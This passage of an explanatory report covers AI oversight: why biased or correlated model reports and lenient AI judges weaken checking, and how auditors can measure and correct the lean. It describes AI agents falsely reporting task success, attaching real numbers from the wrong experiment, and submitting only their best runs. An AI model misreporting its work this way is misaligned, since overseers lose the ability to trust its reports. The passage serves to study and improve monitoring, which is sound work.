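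mean squared error = b² + σ²/n.

The table uses σ = 1. Its last column gives the chance that a 95% confidence interval contains the truth if errors follow a bell curve and the supervisor doesn't know about the bias.

| Reports averaged | Squared error, no bias | Squared error, b = 0.5 | Chance that the interval contains the truth, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 83% |
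| 25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.1% |

Four unbiased reports are enough to bring the error down to 0.25, but no number of biased reports can bring it lower. Reading more of the biased reports also makes the supervisor more confident in the wrong answer, because the interval narrows around a value that is 0.5 too high. The supervisor may not be able to detect the bias from the text, since readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study found the sweetener texts more credible after repeated AI rewriting.

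### Asking a second model

When a second model checks the first, its agreement means little if it makes the same mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the chance that bad work gets through is the chance that the worker is wrong multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts wrong work.

Suppose an agent reports success on 100 tasks and 20 of the reports are false. A checker that accepts one false report in ten lets 2 through. A checker trained on preferences similar to the agent's might be misled by the same reports and let 16 through. If both checkers accept all 80 true reports, about 2% of the reports the first one accepts are false. For the second, the figure is about 17%, only slightly below the 20% before any checking.

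In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' unanimous verdicts were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the models had erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under the same assumption.

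A panel of n models has roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39, which reduces nine votes to about 2.2. On the items that all nine models got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. This shows that models from different companies can err in the same direction, though here that direction was not toward the agreeable.

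Choosing a checker from another developer helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the same formula, even an unlimited panel would provide only about 1.9 independent votes with same-family judges and 2.9 with judges from different families.

The evidence on factual questions is more encouraging. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at questions that one Qwen model answered wrongly in the same way every time. A larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them. Models may share factual errors less often than they share habits of judgment, though the two studies used different models and measures.

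*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the worker did not use. In one of its results, a payment approval rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best equally safe voting rule. For the staff review with two unreadable pages, a new scan would therefore be more useful than having a second model read the old scan.

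### Looking for inconsistent answers

Semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues proposed, needs only one model. It samples several answers to a question, ten in their main tests, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates

H = −Σ p·ln p,

where, in the simplest version, p is the share of the answers in each group. Five equally common answers give H = ln 5, or about 1.61, and the method flags them as unreliable. Ten answers that all falsely state that "no problems were found" give H = 0 and pass.

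The method works well when errors vary. Farquhar and colleagues measured how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the average was 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three alternative methods scored between 0.687 and 0.698.

Tan and colleagues then separated varying errors from consistent ones, counting an error as consistent if 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On the same scale, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means the method tended to rate wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. The method may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

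More recent tests support this. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model gave a false answer, all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. The 99% came from summaries of invented financial texts full of easily confused names. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets.

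One measure based on the probabilities that the model gave to its own words scored between 0.56 and 0.81 with GPT-5.4. But across the datasets, 21% to 56% of the consistent false answers looked more certain by that measure than a typical correct answer.

Rewording a question can expose some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* distinguishes errors that disappear under at least one neutral rewording from those that persist under all of them. A model that always fills gaps with praise could still pass both the repetition and rewording tests.

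Ten different compliments have the same entropy (H = 2.30) as five different compliments mixed with five different complaints, so entropy alone doesn't show whether answers lean favourable. A supervisor who already has the ten samples could find the lean with little extra work by rating each one as favourable or unfavourable.

### How lenient are AI judges?

Many developers leave the checking to AI judges, models that accept or reject other models' work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

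Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with those rates would be right about 91% of the time, while a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Majority voting caught just 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges marked it invalid raised that to 30.9%.

Newer judges do better on a different task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on records of 1,019 attempts by agents to complete tasks on a computer. People had labelled each attempt a success or a failure. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Because 57% of the attempts had failed, equal error rates would have produced a ratio of about 1.3 to one. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, leaned only slightly.

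The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account, so they often accepted false claims of success. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than running the same judge twice. The text was useful, since accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without it, but a judge that depends on the agent's account is not an independent check on that account.

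Other tests give very different error rates. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) covers judges of AI-generated charts, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews results on mathematical answers. *RAILS* (2026) tested nine judges on agents' reports of their own commercial work.

| Judge | What it judged | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 models (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on student programs | Over 75% | Under 4% |
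| LLaVA-Critic-R1 (*ChartJudgeBench*) | Reproduced charts | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| A language model (*Checking the Checkers*) | Mathematical answers | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (*Checking the Checkers*) | Mathematical answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o (Sun and colleagues) | Computer tasks | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Sun and colleagues) | Computer tasks | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Sun and colleagues) | Computer tasks | 11.1% | 8.9% |
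| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Sun and colleagues) | Computer tasks | 12.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*RAILS*) | Agents' commercial reports | 0% | 50% to 58% |

Leniency is common but not universal, and some judges avoid it only by rejecting a lot of good work. In *RAILS*, every judge that passed more than 70% of the legitimate work also passed at least 43% of the defective reports.

AI reviews of scientific papers show the same tendency. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review 165 conference submissions. The models' scores ranged from 7.0 to 8.1 across groups of papers, including rejected ones, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The models found 12.1% of the errors that Alharbi planted, and 22.2% when the prompt included a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper.

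A low detection rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer leans toward being agreeable, because a careless reviewer also misses errors. Detection rates also depend heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With detailed instructions, Gemini's rate rose to 37.3%.

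### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A supervisor can avoid some of these problems by checking a report against the files behind it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) did this for papers that nine AI agents had written about 15 open research problems. An AI judge had already failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agents had invented their results.

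Most of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, run or metric. In a hand-labelled sample of 256 numbers from 18 papers, 211 were results, and 53 of those lacked support. Of the 53, 47 appeared elsewhere in the files, or 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the claims. One paper gave a standard deviation from a different experiment as the error of its proposed method. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, when it was the number of seconds a step took.

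Such a claim is still a confabulation in the broad sense, because nothing supports what the paper reports about the experiment. It resembles the scrambled facts that Ravichander and colleagues found in news summaries. Searching the files for the number won't catch it. A test of that kind accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tries to trace each number to the right source. It finds matching numbers in the result files and compares the labels around them with the words around the number in the paper. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers as decoys. The program certifies a claim only if the words match well enough and the real number scores higher than every decoy.

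Of the 85 certified claims, 78 (92%) were correct. But only 23% of the claims in papers set aside for testing were certified, and more than half of the uncertified claims in those papers were also traceable. A supervisor should treat an uncertified number as still needing a human check, not as evidence of fabrication.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same candidate evidence that the human labellers had seen. It recognized 95% of the supported claims, far more than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the program's 7. All 19 paired a real number with the wrong result. In the cases not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 claims that both methods accepted were correct.

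The study did not measure direction, so it can't show whether the misplaced numbers made the agents' results look better. Researchers could test this by comparing each misplaced number with the correct one, where the files contain it. If the errors don't lean either way, about half of the 47 should make the result look better. A split as uneven as 33 to 14 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the errors were independent, though errors from the same paper may not be independent.

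Tracing also can't detect when an agent reports only the most flattering of its real results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. If an agent repeats an experiment ten times and reports only the best outcome, the reported number will exactly match a real run but will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

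### Can a supervisor subtract the bias?

Overseers can measure a steady bias and subtract it, but they can't do this with the random error in a single report. If reports are 0.5 too favourable on average, subtracting 0.5 reduces the expected squared error of the mean of n reports to σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the random error. With σ = 1, checking 100 reports against the truth would measure the bias to within about 0.2.

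Jain and colleagues applied this idea to their lenient judges. Suppose a judge accepts a share t of valid work and a share a of invalid work. If it accepts a share P of everything it sees, the true share of valid work is

g = (P − a)/(t − a).

The acceptance rates were estimated by fitting a statistical model to all the judges' verdicts, using human-labelled feedback from five models. The largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points with this method, 2.8 with the best voting rule and 17.6 with the worst single judge.

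The correction is sensitive to small errors in P when a judge barely distinguishes good work from bad. With t = 0.96 and a = 0.75, an error of one percentage point in P becomes an error of almost five points in g.

It also requires t and a to stay the same from one set of work to another, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Even if they do, the bias can change with the share of work that is good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work. If 50% of the work is good, the judge accepts too much of it, 60%. If 95% is good, it accepts too little, 87%. The formula can correct both errors, but subtracting a fixed amount can't.

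The rates also vary by model and task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was lenient on computer tasks and very strict on commercial reports. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 conference paper reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by people. The direction can also reverse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which AI graders gave student essays lower scores than humans did.

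A model's leniency can also change within a conversation. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), models with an earlier round of checking and repair in their context raised fewer false alarms and caught slightly fewer real errors. They accepted work more readily, with no detectable improvement in telling good work from bad. The change was useful in this case because most of the false alarms had been fabrications. But a correction for leniency measured without that context would have been wrong.

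A correction can do harm if it is too large or has the wrong sign. If the true bias is b, subtracting c helps only when c lies between zero and 2b. A supervisor who subtracts 0.5 from reports that are already 0.5 too harsh doubles the bias and raises the lowest possible squared error from 0.25 to 1. A single correction can also do harm when the bias differs between users. If a model's error is +3 for an admiring manager and −1 for a hostile one, subtracting the average of +1 leaves errors of +2 and −2.

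Correcting for the average error does not fix individual reports. If a model's staff summaries score people one point too high on average, a company could subtract a point from every score and have an accurate view of its staff overall. It still wouldn't know which employee had received invented praise, or whose formal warning the model had left out.

### How to audit a model for a lean

An audit needs cases where the truth is known, and it should be favourable in some and critical in others. Auditors could blank out two pages in each of 200 complete staff reviews, choosing critical pages in 100 and favourable pages in the other 100. Zubeldia and colleagues used a similar design to test AI reviewers. They made three copies of each paper with planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant, and kept one clean copy to measure false alarms.

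Tests of agents should include both successful and failed tasks. If auditors forge a confirmation for some failed tasks, they should also forge an error message for some successful ones.

People then mark each statement in the output as supported, softened or invented. They also need a separate list, written in advance, of what the output should contain, because omissions are easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. In the staff reviews, auditors could count how many warnings and commendations the summaries leave out. If the summaries omit 30 of 100 warnings but only 10 of 100 commendations, they lean favourable even if they invent nothing.

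Next, the raters compare each invention with the missing page, give it a positive or negative score to mark which way it leans, and note whether the model admitted that the pages were blank. Mirrored prompts show how much of the lean depends on the person asking.

The last step is to compare the result with random error. Suppose the model invents praise for 40 of the 100 critical gaps and criticism for 10 of the 100 favourable ones. If the two error rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 audits.

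A model that leans towards praise can still make equal numbers of favourable and critical errors. Suppose it describes 40% of critical missing pages as favourable and 10% of favourable ones as critical. If 80% of a company's missing pages are favourable, 100 documents will produce about 8 cases of undeserved praise and 8 of undeserved criticism. The errors cancel in the average, but the model is wrong four times as often about the critical pages, which are probably the ones a supervisor most needs to see. Auditors should therefore publish both rates, so that users can apply them to their own mix of documents.

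A smaller bias takes more documents to detect. With a standard deviation of 1, about 32 independent documents give an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. A bias of 0.1 requires almost 800. Running the same document 25 times doesn't count as 25 documents, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

Human labelling is the largest task in an audit. Sun and colleagues needed roughly 800 hours to label their 1,019 agent records, or about 47 minutes each. An AI judge can score most of a large audit if people label a random sample and measure separately how often the judge misses undeserved praise and undeserved criticism. Auditors should take a new sample whenever the model, the instructions or the kind of document changes, because any of these can change the bias.
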